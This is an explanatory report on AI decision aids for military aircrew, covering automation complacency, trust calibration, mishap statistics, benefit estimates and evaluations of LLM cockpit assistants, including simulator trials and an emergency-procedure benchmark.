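# AI decision support for military pilots: error reduction, trust and automation complacency

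## What a cockpit decision aid does, and how people misuse one

A cockpit decision aid gives a crew information, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Warning lights and ground-proximity alarms have done this for decades. Armed forces are now testing machine-learning tools that help aircrew diagnose failures, stay clear of the ground, keep track of threats and choose targets. Such tools can prevent serious errors, but they can also cause new ones when a crew stops checking them or follows wrong advice. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from airline pilots, laboratory volunteers and older automation with hand-written rules, so a military buyer has to judge how far it applies to its own crews and tools.

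In a hypothetical case, a pilot alone in a single-engine jet, forty minutes from base, sees the low-oil-pressure light come on. The engine may be losing oil and could soon seize, or the switch that works the light may have failed. If the engine is losing oil, the pilot should head for the nearest runway and be ready to eject. If only the switch has failed, diverting would needlessly end the sortie and might mean landing on a short, wet runway. The oil pressure gauge, which has its own sensor, reads low but within limits. A tablet on the pilot's knee processes the engine data and displays "Probable switch fault. Continue and monitor."

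The software behind that display could be a few dozen rules or a large language model (LLM), a machine-learning model that is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in response to requests. Developers often pair an LLM with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software first looks up passages in chosen documents, such as the aircraft's manuals, and the model uses them to answer.

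### Four jobs for automation

The usual way of sorting such systems comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and split the work into four jobs, roughly in the order a person deals with a problem.

| Job | Cockpit example | What the pilot still has to do |
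|---|---|---|
| Gather information | The oil pressure light | Find the cause, choose a response, act |
| Analyse it | A tool that displays "probable switch fault" | Check the diagnosis, choose a response, act |
| Recommend or select an action | A ranked list: return to base, divert, prepare to eject | Accept or reject the ranking, act |
| Carry the action out | An automatic recovery that rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up | Cancel the manoeuvre if it is unnecessary, then resume flying |

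Real equipment can fit more than one of these categories. The light does a little analysis, since it compares pressure with a limit. The tablet gives both a diagnosis, "switch fault", and a recommendation, "continue". A buyer who thinks of it as a diagnosis tool may overlook the recommendation.

Designers can also automate each job a little or a lot. Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale of automation for choosing an action. At the lowest step, the computer offers no help. Higher up, it offers every option, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. Above those steps, it acts if the human approves, then acts unless the human objects in time. At the top, it acts on its own and ignores the human. A decision aid goes no higher than the step where the human must approve.

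An automatic recovery system flies the aircraft instead of advising the pilot, so it isn't strictly a decision aid. It still belongs here because it deals with the same kind of pilot error, above all controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), a crash in which a pilot mistakenly flies a working aircraft into the ground. Like a warning light, it can also produce a nuisance activation, meaning a warning or automatic manoeuvre that the pilot did not need.

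A decision aid changes the pilot's task. When a tablet explains why a warning light came on, the pilot has to decide whether the tablet's answer is right instead of working out the cause, and that is not always easier.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

In a rule-based aid, an engineer writes the logic, such as a rule that turns on a light if oil pressure stays below a set value for a set number of seconds. Another engineer can read the rule and work out when it will fail. Developers build a machine-learned aid from examples rather than a written diagnostic rule. They might collect thousands of recorded engine faults with known causes, and a training program then adjusts numerical weights until the aid's outputs match the records.

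Aviation safety has long depended on designers starting from what the aircraft must do, deriving requirements for each part and tracing every line of the design back to those requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, explains in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that this tracing stops at a learned component. A neural network may contain thousands of weights that do simple arithmetic, and no one can connect a given weight to a requirement. Engineers also normally list the ways a part can fail and the effects of each failure, but the FAA warns that a learned component's abnormal behaviour may be impossible even to identify.

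The data also limit what the tool can do. If the records contain two hundred failed switches and three slow leaks, the tool may do well on average but badly on leaks. EASA, the FAA's European counterpart, lists changes in operating context, data quality, cyber threats and model updates among the things that can disrupt a data-driven system (EASA, 2026). An earlier EASA concept paper adds that people may be unable to understand why a complex model behaves as it does.

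Updates deserve particular attention from anyone buying for a squadron. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing as they operate. A learned system can pass a safety assessment before use, but every new version must be assessed again, which limits how often a developer can issue one. There is no way to qualify each version of a learning system, and the FAA treats this problem as a research topic. Even a well-tested update can cause problems for crews. Retraining that improves the tool's answers on leaks may also change its answers on electrical faults, so what a pilot learned about the old version's weaknesses may be out of date.

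The older research on automation is still relevant. The FAA holds that problems between people and automation are human-factors problems, and that regulators should treat them as AI problems only where AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. That seems right for a pilot who doesn't look at a gauge, but it is less reassuring where the remedy depends on telling the crew in advance when the aid will be wrong.

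### Trust, and what people actually do

In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Everyday talk about these tools confuses the two, mixing what a pilot feels about the tablet with what the pilot does with it. Trust is the attitude of expecting the system to help achieve one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving a task to the system or acting on its output, and researchers measure it by observing what the person does.

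Lee and See treat trust as one step in a sequence. Information and experience give a person beliefs about the system, those beliefs shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it. A pilot may trust the tablet but have no time to open it, or find that typing a question takes more effort than the answer is worth. Another pilot may distrust it and follow it anyway, because workload, the mental demand of a task relative to what the person can handle, is too high to seek a second opinion. A buyer therefore can't tell from a high score on a trust questionnaire whether crews will use the tool well.

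Compliance is the kind of reliance in which a person acts when the system prompts or recommends an action. A pilot who turns for the nearest runway because the light came on is complying. A pilot who doesn't check the gauge because the light is off is also relying on the system, but without being prompted. Some alarm researchers use "reliance" only for this second behaviour.

Safety depends on calibration, the match between a person's trust or reliance and the system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. They add that trust can be too coarse, barely changing when the system's ability changes a lot, or too general, attaching to the whole device when it should attach to one function. Suppose the tablet is right in 95 of 100 electrical faults and 60 of 100 oil faults. A pilot who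 expects it to be right nine times in ten, whatever the fault, trusts it slightly too little on electrical faults and far too much on oil faults.

The FAA avoids speaking of trust in AI because it believes human-sounding language blurs who is responsible and encourages pilots to expect human-like failures. Lee and See start from the observation that people respond to technology socially. These points are compatible, so a manual should describe the tablet as equipment, and a test team should still expect some pilots to treat it as a colleague.

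### Complacency, bias and the errors that follow

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants, and so missing its failures. In a well-known airline case from 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost thrust on one engine while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot applied left-wing-down control to offset the uneven thrust, which hid the growing problem from the crew. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled to the right and dived about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. They had relied on the autopilot and had not watched the flight instruments closely enough, though the failed engine was also a powerful distraction.

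Automation bias is relying on an aid's output instead of looking at the evidence oneself. The pilot with the oil light shows it by reading "probable switch fault" and never checking the oil temperature gauge, which would help confirm or rule out that diagnosis. Automation bias differs from complacency, which concerns how often a person checks during routine operation rather than what they count as evidence when making a decision. The two overlap a good deal, and Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey trace both to the way people allocate attention.

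The errors come in two forms. An omission error means missing a problem because the aid did not report it. If the switch had failed earlier in the flight, the light would have stayed dark while the oil drained, and a pilot waiting for the light would have missed the falling gauge. A commission error means following an aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. Here the pilot follows the tablet's "switch fault" message and flies on towards base while the gauge drops and the oil temperature climbs.

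An accident investigator has to be careful with these labels. Missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because a pilot who checks a very reliable system as often as its reliability warrants will still sometimes miss one. Following bad advice is a commission error only if the crew could have seen evidence against it. If the gauge and temperature readings were both consistent with the tablet's advice, the fault lies with the tablet or its sensors, and retraining the pilot won't help.

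### Ignoring a good aid

Operators can also neglect useful automation, which gets less attention than over-reliance and can do as much harm. Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues likewise noted in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that operators often do both. Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefit of having them.

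False alarms are a common cause, and Parasuraman and Riley pointed to the reason why there are so many. Designers set the trade-off between false alarms and missed events without allowing for how rare the event is. Let *b* be the share of flights with a real oil leak, *h* the chance that the light comes on when there is one, and *f* the chance that it comes on when there isn't. The chance that a lit warning is genuine is then

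*hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In an invented example, the light catches 99% of leaks and comes on falsely in 1% of healthy flights, and leaks occur on one flight in 10,000. The formula gives a probability of just under 1% that there is a leak when the light comes on. Roughly 99 in 100 warnings are therefore false, even though an engineer could truthfully call the light 99% accurate.

Pilots who see that light often will understandably learn to dismiss it. Yet the warning raises the chance of a leak about a hundredfold, from one in 10,000 to one in 100. That justifies a five-second look at the gauges but not ejecting. A crew can go wrong by acting on the light without checking or by ignoring it, and a long run of false alarms makes them less likely to check.

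Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the people operating it, leaving the crew with whatever the machine doesn't do. They argued that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, so a good share of what looks like pilot error starts with procurement decisions.

### What military flying changes

In an airline crew, one pilot can fly while the other reads the checklist and looks at the gauges. The pilot of a single-seat fighter does all of this alone. Checking the tablet takes time and attention away from flying, watching for other aircraft and talking on the radio, and pilots often have the least time to check its advice when that advice would help most.

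Physical loads also limit how much advice a pilot can take in. In a 9 g turn, a head and helmet that weigh 6 kg on the ground press down with the weight of 54 kg. Blood drains from the eyes and brain, vision narrows, and the pilot may black out. A pilot in that state can't read a paragraph of explanation, so the advice has to be a word, a symbol or a tone, which leaves out the reasons the pilot would need in order to question it.

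Unlike a failing oil switch, an enemy can choose when to cause an error. Opponents use decoys, jam radars and transmit false navigation signals, and if they learn what makes a machine-learned aid fail, they will try to produce those conditions. This makes it much harder for pilots to calibrate their trust, because an aid's past reliability is a guide only while conditions stay similar. Pilots who have judged an aid correctly through years of exercises could trust it far too much in the first week of a war.

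Lastly, some of these decisions kill people. A wrong diagnosis may destroy an aircraft and kill its pilot. A wrong target may kill people who had no part in the decision, and the strike cannot be undone. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the common reassurance that a human will approve each strike gives a false sense of security, since putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself prevent automation bias. She also thinks that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage the problem, because they control their own training and equipment testing.

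Kahn's conclusion allows for heavy reliance on automation in some tasks. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the climb-out attitude more safely than they could, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Their instructions in the flight manual are to "remain out of the loop" while watching closely. This reliance is well calibrated because a catapult launch is a narrow task that hardly varies, and the system has a long record. Target identification against a deceptive enemy has none of those advantages. A pilot with four seconds to press a consent button and no independent view of the target can satisfy a rule requiring human approval without exercising any judgment.

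## Choosing which pilot errors to target

A buyer should first decide which error the aid should prevent, because a tool that helps with one kind of mistake may be useless against another. Accident records are the obvious place to start, but a cockpit tool could prevent fewer of the many human errors they list than a careless reader would assume.

### How mishap boards classify human error

The US armed forces call accidents "mishaps" and grade them by severity. Class A, the worst grade, covers a mishap that causes a death or permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft or costs at least $2.5 million. Investigators describe the human factors in a mishap with codes from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels. Acts are what the crew or other operators did wrong, such as skipping a checklist item. Preconditions are circumstances that made the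 act more likely, such as fatigue or poor visibility. The other two levels cover supervision within the unit and the wider organisation's influence, including its funding and staffing.

Suppose a tired pilot becomes disoriented in cloud and flies into a hill. A board might record a breakdown in visual scan as the act, with spatial disorientation and fatigue as preconditions. It might add that a supervisor chose a pilot with little recent experience, and that the organisation set too fast a pace of operations. A cockpit tool could help with perhaps two of these five codes.

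The best-known figures come from the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, which Congress created after a run of fatal crashes. Its *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) covered more than 6,000 non-combat mishaps from fiscal years 2013 to 2018, which killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft. Citing historical records, the report attributed 80% of aviation mishaps to human factors and the rest to aircraft faults, birds and weather. The 80% includes mistakes by maintenance crews, so it does not measure pilot error alone.

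The Commission also found that 43% of the codes in Class A reports were acts, 38% preconditions, 10% organisational and 9% supervisory. These are shares of codes, not of mishaps, and people confuse the two. For example, Marine Corps Times' *pilots maintainers are worn out and under trained aviation safety commission says* (2020) reported that human error caused about 43% of mishaps. In the example of the hill, only one code in five is an act, but that doesn't mean human error played a part in only a fifth of such crashes.

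Most accidents do involve human error, but they can have other causes too. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026) is testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), about a tiltrotor with a poor safety record. Human error during operations made up 138 of the 242 reported causes of serious Osprey accidents, and failed parts made up 73. One accident can have several causes, and defence officials told the GAO that Osprey accidents often combine a failed part with a human error. The human-error group also includes poor supervision and training, which a cockpit display will not fix.

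An error code also leaves out most of what a tool designer needs to know. Investigators applied "Procedure Not Followed Correctly" most often in the Commission's Class A reports, but that code doesn't show whether the pilot forgot the procedure, misread it, skipped it on purpose or ran out of time. A tablet that displays the right page helps with the first two and probably not with the others. "Wrong Choice of Action During an Operation", also among the top three, is a judgement made after the crash, and it doesn't show whether any sensor on the aircraft held the information that would have led to a better choice.

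The coding is also patchy. One expert told the Commission that about seven in ten Class A reports cite at least one HFACS code, compared with three in ten reports on the much less severe Class C mishaps. In the Air Force's Class A data, "No Data" appears 470 times and the most common actual code appears 49 times. The Navy's ten most common Class A codes are all acts, while the Army's list starts with overconfidence and poor visibility. A contrast this complete suggests that investigators in the two services fill in the form differently, even allowing for differences in their flying. The Flight Safety Foundation described an earlier GAO review that found no consensus between the safety centres and the Pentagon on how to report human-factors data.

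A buyer should use the codes to find relevant reports and then read the narratives. For each crash, the buyer should ask when a correct warning could first have reached the pilot, what data the warning would have needed, and what the pilot could still have done.

### What the recent figures show

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reported 54 Class A aviation mishaps across the US armed forces in fiscal year 2024, the most since 2018, and 39 in 2025. The Pentagon set up a task force in January 2026 in response to the 2024 peak. However, these numbers are small enough that, if the underlying risk and flying hours had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 2024 and 2025 about one time in seven.

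*Severe non-combat military aviation 'mishaps' up from 2025, data shows* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported in July that accidents across all branches had already passed the previous year's total. But the Air Force had recorded only 11 Class A mishaps by late May, its lowest rate this decade. The Navy finished the fiscal year with 16, its most since 2014, according to *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* (Walsh, 2026).

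The Navy's total shows why a buyer has to check which kinds of mishap a figure includes. Of the 16 mishaps in 2026, 11 involved crewed aircraft in flight, three happened on the ground and two involved unmanned aircraft. In 2025 there were also 11 crewed flight mishaps, out of a total of 12 (Naval Safety Command, 2026). The whole increase therefore came from ground and unmanned mishaps, which an aid for aircrew would not prevent. Crewed flight mishaps are still a problem, since 11 is above the ten-year average of 8.2.

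In the Commission's figures, the overall mishap rate rose between 2007–2012 and 2013–2018, but the Class A rate fell slightly, from 1.41 to 1.33 per 100,000 flight hours. The rise was in Class C, where nearly half were ground mishaps, most of them connected with maintenance. Of the 300 Class A mishaps, 252 were flight mishaps, and the Commission found that investigators blamed aircrew error for the vast majority of flight mishaps. Serious flight mishaps are therefore the right group to search for errors that an aid could prevent.

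Helicopter units have a similar record. FLYING's *Army, Air National Guard Helicopter Accidents a Result of Human Error* reports on a GAO study of 298 National Guard accidents between 2012 and 2021, which killed 28 people. The main cause was human error, such as overconfidence, poor communication and neglect of training standards. An aid might help a crew communicate, but it is hard to see how it would reduce overconfidence or neglect of training standards. Overconfident pilots may also be the least inclined to consult it.

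### How much time, and how good the data

HFACS codes don't record how long a pilot had to act, so the times in this table are rough judgements.

| Error | Time the pilot has | Data available to an aid |
|---|---|---|
| Losing awareness and flying into the ground | Seconds, or none if unconscious | Good: position, attitude and a terrain map |
| Misdiagnosing a failure | Often minutes, sometimes seconds | Mixed: many sensors, few examples of rare faults |
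| Using outdated threat information | Minutes before reaching the threat, seconds after a missile launch | Goes stale quickly, and the enemy tries to falsify it |
| Attacking the wrong target | Seconds to many minutes | Often poor, with little reliable feedback |

CFIT offers the clearest case for automation. The National Commission, citing Air Force statistics, attributed 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to it. Its share of aircraft losses is less certain, and two Air Force Research Laboratory sources disagree. *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* (Wetsig) attributes roughly half of all F-16 losses to CFIT, while *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) gives 26% of aircraft losses, which may include aircraft other than F-16s. An earlier article in Air & Space Forces Magazine fits the lower figure better, since it attributes 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air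 collisions and says these destroy almost as many aircraft as CFIT.

On either figure, CFIT accounts for a larger share of deaths than of aircraft losses, probably because pilots seldom eject before a crash they don't see coming. A buyer who counts only aircraft losses will therefore undervalue a tool that prevents CFIT.

The causes of pilot error include disorientation, blackout under g, fixation on a target and overload. A disoriented pilot usually feels sure of which way is up and has no reason to consult an aid, so the aid has to give a warning without being asked. In late 2014, two F-16 pilots died within about a month of each other, one after becoming disoriented during an intercept and the other after losing his bearings on a landing approach. A pilot who has blacked out can't respond to any warning, which is the main argument for Auto GCAS, the automatic recovery system now on later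 F-16s.

Failures such as the one signalled by the oil light usually leave more time, but the sensor may be at fault, and there are few records of rare faults. The Osprey accidents that combine a failed part with a human error are the natural place to look for cases where a better diagnosis would have helped. Even in those cases, an aid would repeat any gaps in the guidance it draws on. After an Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight, investigators found that the programme office had not communicated earlier risk findings about the proprotor gearbox, which limited the services' chances to change their guidance and training.

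Threat information goes out of date. A missile launcher may move within hours, and a map showing its old position looks just as authoritative as a current one. Crews can lack information even in peacetime. Before the 2025 collision near Washington between an Army helicopter and an airliner, which killed 67 people, two broken radio transmissions kept critical details from the helicopter crew, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US Army report cites systematic failures in 2025 helicopter and jet collision*. Software that relied on the same transmissions would have missed the same details, so an aid would need a separate source to help. It should also show how old its information is.

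Target identification has the weakest data of the four. A warm vehicle of about the right size may be a decoy, and crews often never learn for certain what they hit. Developers therefore have few reliable examples to train on, and pilots get little of the feedback they need to calibrate their trust.

Mishap statistics are little help with these last two errors, because they largely leave out combat. White's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight* describes an F/A-18 that fell off the carrier *Truman* as the ship manoeuvred during a missile attack. Because direct combat caused the loss, the Navy did not report it as a mishap. A buyer of a threat or targeting aid needs records from combat and large exercises instead.

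### Estimating the benefit

A rough estimate shows which facts matter most before anyone pays for a trial. The number of mishaps an aid prevents each year is

*N* × *d* × *a* − *m*,

where *N* is the yearly number of mishaps of the chosen type, *d* is the share the aid would detect, *a* is the share of those detected in which the crew acts in time, and *m* is the number of new mishaps the aid causes.

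Suppose an air force is considering a ground-collision warning for its fighters, which fly into the ground twice a year (*N* = 2). Its terrain data is good, so the aid detects 90% of these crashes (*d* = 0.9). Pilots respond in time to one warning in five (*a* = 0.2), and once in fifty years a pilot reacts to a false warning by pulling up into another aircraft (*m* = 0.02). The estimate is 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.34, or about one aircraft saved every three years.

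Doubling any of the first three terms would double the crashes avoided, so their relative importance depends on how far each could plausibly change. The next table varies one term at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

| Term | Assumed range | Net aircraft saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per year, *N* | 1 to 3 | 0.16 to 0.52 |
| Share detected, *d* | 0.8 to 1 | 0.30 to 0.38 |
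| Share in which the crew acts in time, *a* | 0 to 0.9 | −0.02 to 1.60 |
| Crashes added, *m* | 0.1 to 0 | 0.26 to 0.36 |

The crew's response matters most, and there is some evidence for the low end of its range. Before Auto GCAS, engineers fitted the F-16 with six different warning systems, and the programme manager, Amy Burns, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Some pilots were unable to respond, and others ignored or switched off warnings that came too early. Burns was promoting the replacement, and the warnings could have prevented some accidents without lowering the rate if flying became riskier over the same years. Even so, this is a poor result for six systems. Better detection would barely have helped. The range in the table goes up to 0.9 because a system that flies the recovery itself does not depend on the pilot's response.

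A buyer should also check that *N* is current. The F-16's historical CFIT rate comes from a fleet that mostly lacked automatic recovery, so using it to justify another ground-warning aid for the later F-16s would count crashes that Auto GCAS already prevents. Official projections need the same check. Wetsig reports a Pentagon estimate that a combined system for avoiding ground and mid-air collisions would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040 across the F-16 and F-35 fleets, but that total is hard to judge without the values assumed for each term.

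Accident counts won't show afterwards whether the decision aid reduced crashes. A fleet that averages two crashes a year will have none in about one year in seven by chance. Distinguishing a true rate of 2 from one of 1.66 with the usual statistical confidence would take more than a century of records both before and after the change. The values of *d*, *a* and *m* therefore have to come from tests with crews.

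For a diagnosis aid, the last term can matter most. Suppose misdiagnosed failures destroy one aircraft every two years, the aid diagnoses 70% of those cases correctly, and pilots act in time on 80% of the correct diagnoses. The aid then prevents 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28 losses a year. But pilots will also consult it about faults they would have handled correctly alone. Suppose there are 400 of these a year and the aid gives dangerous advice on 2%, or eight. If pilots follow a quarter of that advice without checking, and one in ten of those cases ends in a crash, the aid causes 0.2 losses a year and the net benefit is 0.08. If they follow half of it without checking, the aid causes 0.4 losses a year, more than it prevents.

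## Language-model assistants for in-flight emergencies

A pilot who sees a warning light can ask an LLM assistant what it means instead of searching a manual. That saves time, but it only helps if the answer is right or the pilot can tell that it is wrong. Developers have tried such assistants in simulators and in at least one Air Force jet, but most measurements published so far come from small simulator studies and from software tests without a pilot.

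### From warning light to answer

In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) describe a complete assistant they built at Stanford University for the X-Plane flight simulator, with the Airbus A320neo as the example aircraft. When a master warning or master caution comes on, or the pilot asks for help, the software collects the flight data, the autopilot's settings and every message on the aircraft's fault display. A relay server adds nearby airports, with their runways and weather, to the request it prepares for the language model.

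A real aircraft can give a model wrong readings, whereas a simulator does so only if someone programs a fault into it. If an oil pressure sensor has frozen at its last healthy value, the model receives a normal-looking reading and may confidently diagnose a switch fault. Missing data can also mislead a model. The three professional pilots who tried LeRAAT wanted it to have more information about runway directions, and also the official notices that announce things like closed runways. Without those notices, an assistant could recommend diverting to a closed runway.

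The developers prepare the manuals in advance. One program extracts the text from each PDF and cuts it into short, overlapping chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The overlap makes a cut less likely to separate a procedure from its warnings, but this can still happen. For example, crews usually correct a fuel imbalance by feeding both engines from the fuller tank, but if the cause is a leak, this can drain usable fuel overboard. A chunk with the steps but not the leak warning could be worse than no chunk at all. Text extraction can also scramble tables and lose diagrams.

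When the request comes in, the software converts it into the same kind of list and picks the ten chunks whose lists are closest. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. However, a chunk can be close in meaning and still apply to the wrong aircraft. Suppose two variants of a fighter have different engines, and their oil-pressure procedures differ only in one limit. Both procedures will be almost equally close to the pilot's question, so a database that holds both manuals may return the wrong one. The same can happen if an old revision is left in the database. A squadron can avoid this by loading only the current manual for each aircraft, but someone must then keep every tablet up to date.

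Finally, LeRAAT's relay server combines the ten chunks with the flight data, fault messages and airport information, and sends everything to the LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an instruction to be concise. An LLM generates its answer piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next, and it is not constrained to copy the manual. It may omit a caution to save space, merge two procedures or add a step that no manual contains. Developers call such plausible but false output hallucination. Schlichting and colleagues use RAG to reduce it, and warn that it is hard to spot without a separate check. They also rely on restrictive prompts and the pilot's final authority, but that authority is a safeguard only if the pilot has the time and means to check the answer.

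### How often the search misses

Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, tested the retrieval step on the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light training aircraft. Their software stores each page as an image, which preserves the diagrams and tables. Across 400 test questions, the five pages it retrieved included the correct one 93.37% of the time, so the LLM had to answer roughly one question in 15 without the page it needed. LeRAAT searches different documents with different software, so its rate could be better or worse.

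Pilots' questions in flight may be harder than the test questions, which another LLM wrote after reading the manual. Four specialists reviewed the test questions and rewrote the unrealistic ones, but a stressed pilot who types "oil light flickering, gauge ok?" may use few of the manual's words. Some answers also need more than one page. If an answer needs three pages and the software finds each one 93.37% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all three about 81% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because software that finds one page on a subject is more likely to find the rest.

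Ha and colleagues also report that the generated answers had 87.20% "semantic similarity" to the correct ones. This is an automatic score for closeness in meaning, not the share of answers that were right. An answer with "flaps 10" where the manual has "flaps up" could score well if everything else matched.

Response time also matters more in the air than in a hangar. The software took about 12 seconds to retrieve the pages and another five to generate an answer. That is fast for a mechanic who would otherwise search for several minutes, but a jet at 400 knots covers nearly two nautical miles in those 17 seconds. The delay is acceptable for a slow oil leak but far too long for an engine failure just after take-off.

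### Two pilots who took bad advice

In *A Pilot Study*, an MIT-led experiment by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, wrong advice from an LLM contributed to two simulated crashes. The researchers recruited 23 volunteer pilots to fly a Beech G36, a single-engine light aircraft, in a desktop simulator. The flights started from the mountain airport at Telluride, Colorado, on a very hot day with the aircraft at its maximum weight, so it could barely climb.

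One group had a chat assistant built on the language model Claude 3 Opus, which retrieved material from a database of aircraft manuals, runway information and YouTube flying videos. The other group had LISA, the researchers' own system, which monitors the instruments and gives short alerts without being asked.

In the second of two scenarios, the pilots needed to take off with the flaps up. They could find this setting in the aircraft's 419-page handbook, but most pilots learn a different one in training aircraft. Nine of the eleven pilots with the chat assistant didn't use it. The other two did, and both crashed after it gave them the usual advice for training aircraft, to extend the flaps slightly. These were commission errors, because the handbook contradicted the advice. The assistant also did harm by reassuring pilots who might otherwise have looked up the setting.

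RAG did not prevent this mistake even though the database included the aircraft's manuals, which contained the right answer. The search may have missed the page, or the LLM may have given the common answer despite having the page. The YouTube videos could have made the error more likely if they mostly showed training aircraft. Buyers should therefore ask what else is in the database besides the approved manuals, and why.

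The experiment shows how a hallucination can contribute to a crash, but not how often this happens. Seven of the eleven pilots in this group crashed, including both who used the assistant and five of the nine who ignored it. Even if its advice had made no difference, there was a 38% chance that both users would be among the seven. Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, and a current model might well get the flap question right.

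All the pilots with LISA climbed safely in this scenario. In the first scenario, a partial engine failure reduced engine speed during take-off, and the only safe choice was to stay on the ground. With LISA, 80% of pilots did so, while everyone with the chat assistant took off and crashed. The comparison favours LISA, because it received live engine data, while the chat assistant had a description of the aircraft and route and waited for questions. The researchers also designed LISA, which relies on past accident reports, and chose the scenarios used to test it. Even so, a pilot who hasn't noticed low engine speed has no reason to ask about it, so an assistant that only answers questions is little help. LeRAAT can start on its own, but only after the aircraft has raised a warning.

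Nine pilots stopped using the chat assistant after a single flight. Arnold and colleagues attributed this to frustration and lost trust, and many users disliked the assistant's long answers. A buyer could therefore pay for a capable assistant that crews leave switched off.

### The Learjet trial

The assistant closest to what a military buyer might consider comes from the same Stanford laboratory as LeRAAT. Beach reports in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* that 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried it in a Learjet 25, a small business jet, at Edwards Air Force Base. The assistant ran on an iPad and used RAG to search documents. The pilots flew two purpose-built scenarios, one with the assistant and one without, so the team could study how it affected workload, decision-making and the diagnosis of confusing failures.

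FlightGlobal reported that the team was still analysing the results after Stanford publicised the trial in January 2026. No effect size is public, so a buyer can't yet use the trial to estimate how many errors the assistant would prevent or cause. The trial's 24 pilots may be enough to show a large average benefit, but not to rule out a rare, dangerous mistake.

LeRAAT's earlier trial provides only limited evidence because it had just three pilots. They flew one scenario with a suspected fuel leak and another with two failed hydraulic pumps on final approach. Those who followed the advice resolved the problem faster than those who didn't, and all three praised LeRAAT's help with choosing where to divert. But a pilot who accepts advice without checking it will also be quick, and Schlichting and colleagues caution that speed isn't necessarily a measure of success.

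The Learjet pilots, whom FlightGlobal describes as test pilot students, may not behave like squadron pilots. Their course teaches them to look for faults in new equipment, so they might catch errors that a tired line pilot would miss, or distrust the tool more than it deserves. Captain Jorge Cervantes, a student on the test team, told Beach that the flights helped him understand what information pilots trusted and which follow-up questions they asked under pressure. Those observations could be as useful to a buyer as the average scores.

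Beach compares the assistant to a highly advanced "Ctrl + F". The comparison fits how the assistant retrieves information but not how it answers, because a word search takes the pilot to the manual's own text, whereas an LLM writes new text that may differ from it. The team worked to reduce hallucinations, and its newer version can speak to pilots and process images. In *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the laboratory, told Muntean that such systems are promising but that the industry has "a long way to go" in hardening the technology and earning trust.

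### The same emergency, three times

Software tests can repeat an emergency far more often than flight trials can. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated cockpit in which an LLM reads instruments and sets switches while an imaginary captain flies. Its 73 tasks are based on the emergency procedures of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44, and include engine fires, electrical fires and failed alternators.

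A run counts as a success only if the model reaches every required end state and breaks none of the task's safety constraints. The 73 tasks have 259 such constraints in total. One, for example, forbids opening the cabin vents before an electrical fire is out. Resetting the switch afterwards doesn't cancel the violation. The researchers ran each of 12 models three times on every task, for a total of 2,628 runs. This table shows five of the models.

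| Model | Successful runs | Tasks with three successes in three runs | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks, and in 42 of the 102 runs on the other 34. Its overall success rate was 72.6%. If each run had independently had that chance of success, the model would have succeeded in all three runs on only about 28 tasks (38%). It was therefore dependable on some emergencies and erratic or poor on others.

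Inconsistent answers matter because pilots learn what a tool can do by using it. A pilot who gets a complete answer when practising an electrical fire in the simulator might reasonably expect the same in the air. If the tool then leaves out a step, the practice has made the pilot's trust less accurate. If a tool always fails on electrical fires, an instructor can tell pilots not to use it for those, but pilots can't learn to work around a tool that fails one time in three for no visible reason.

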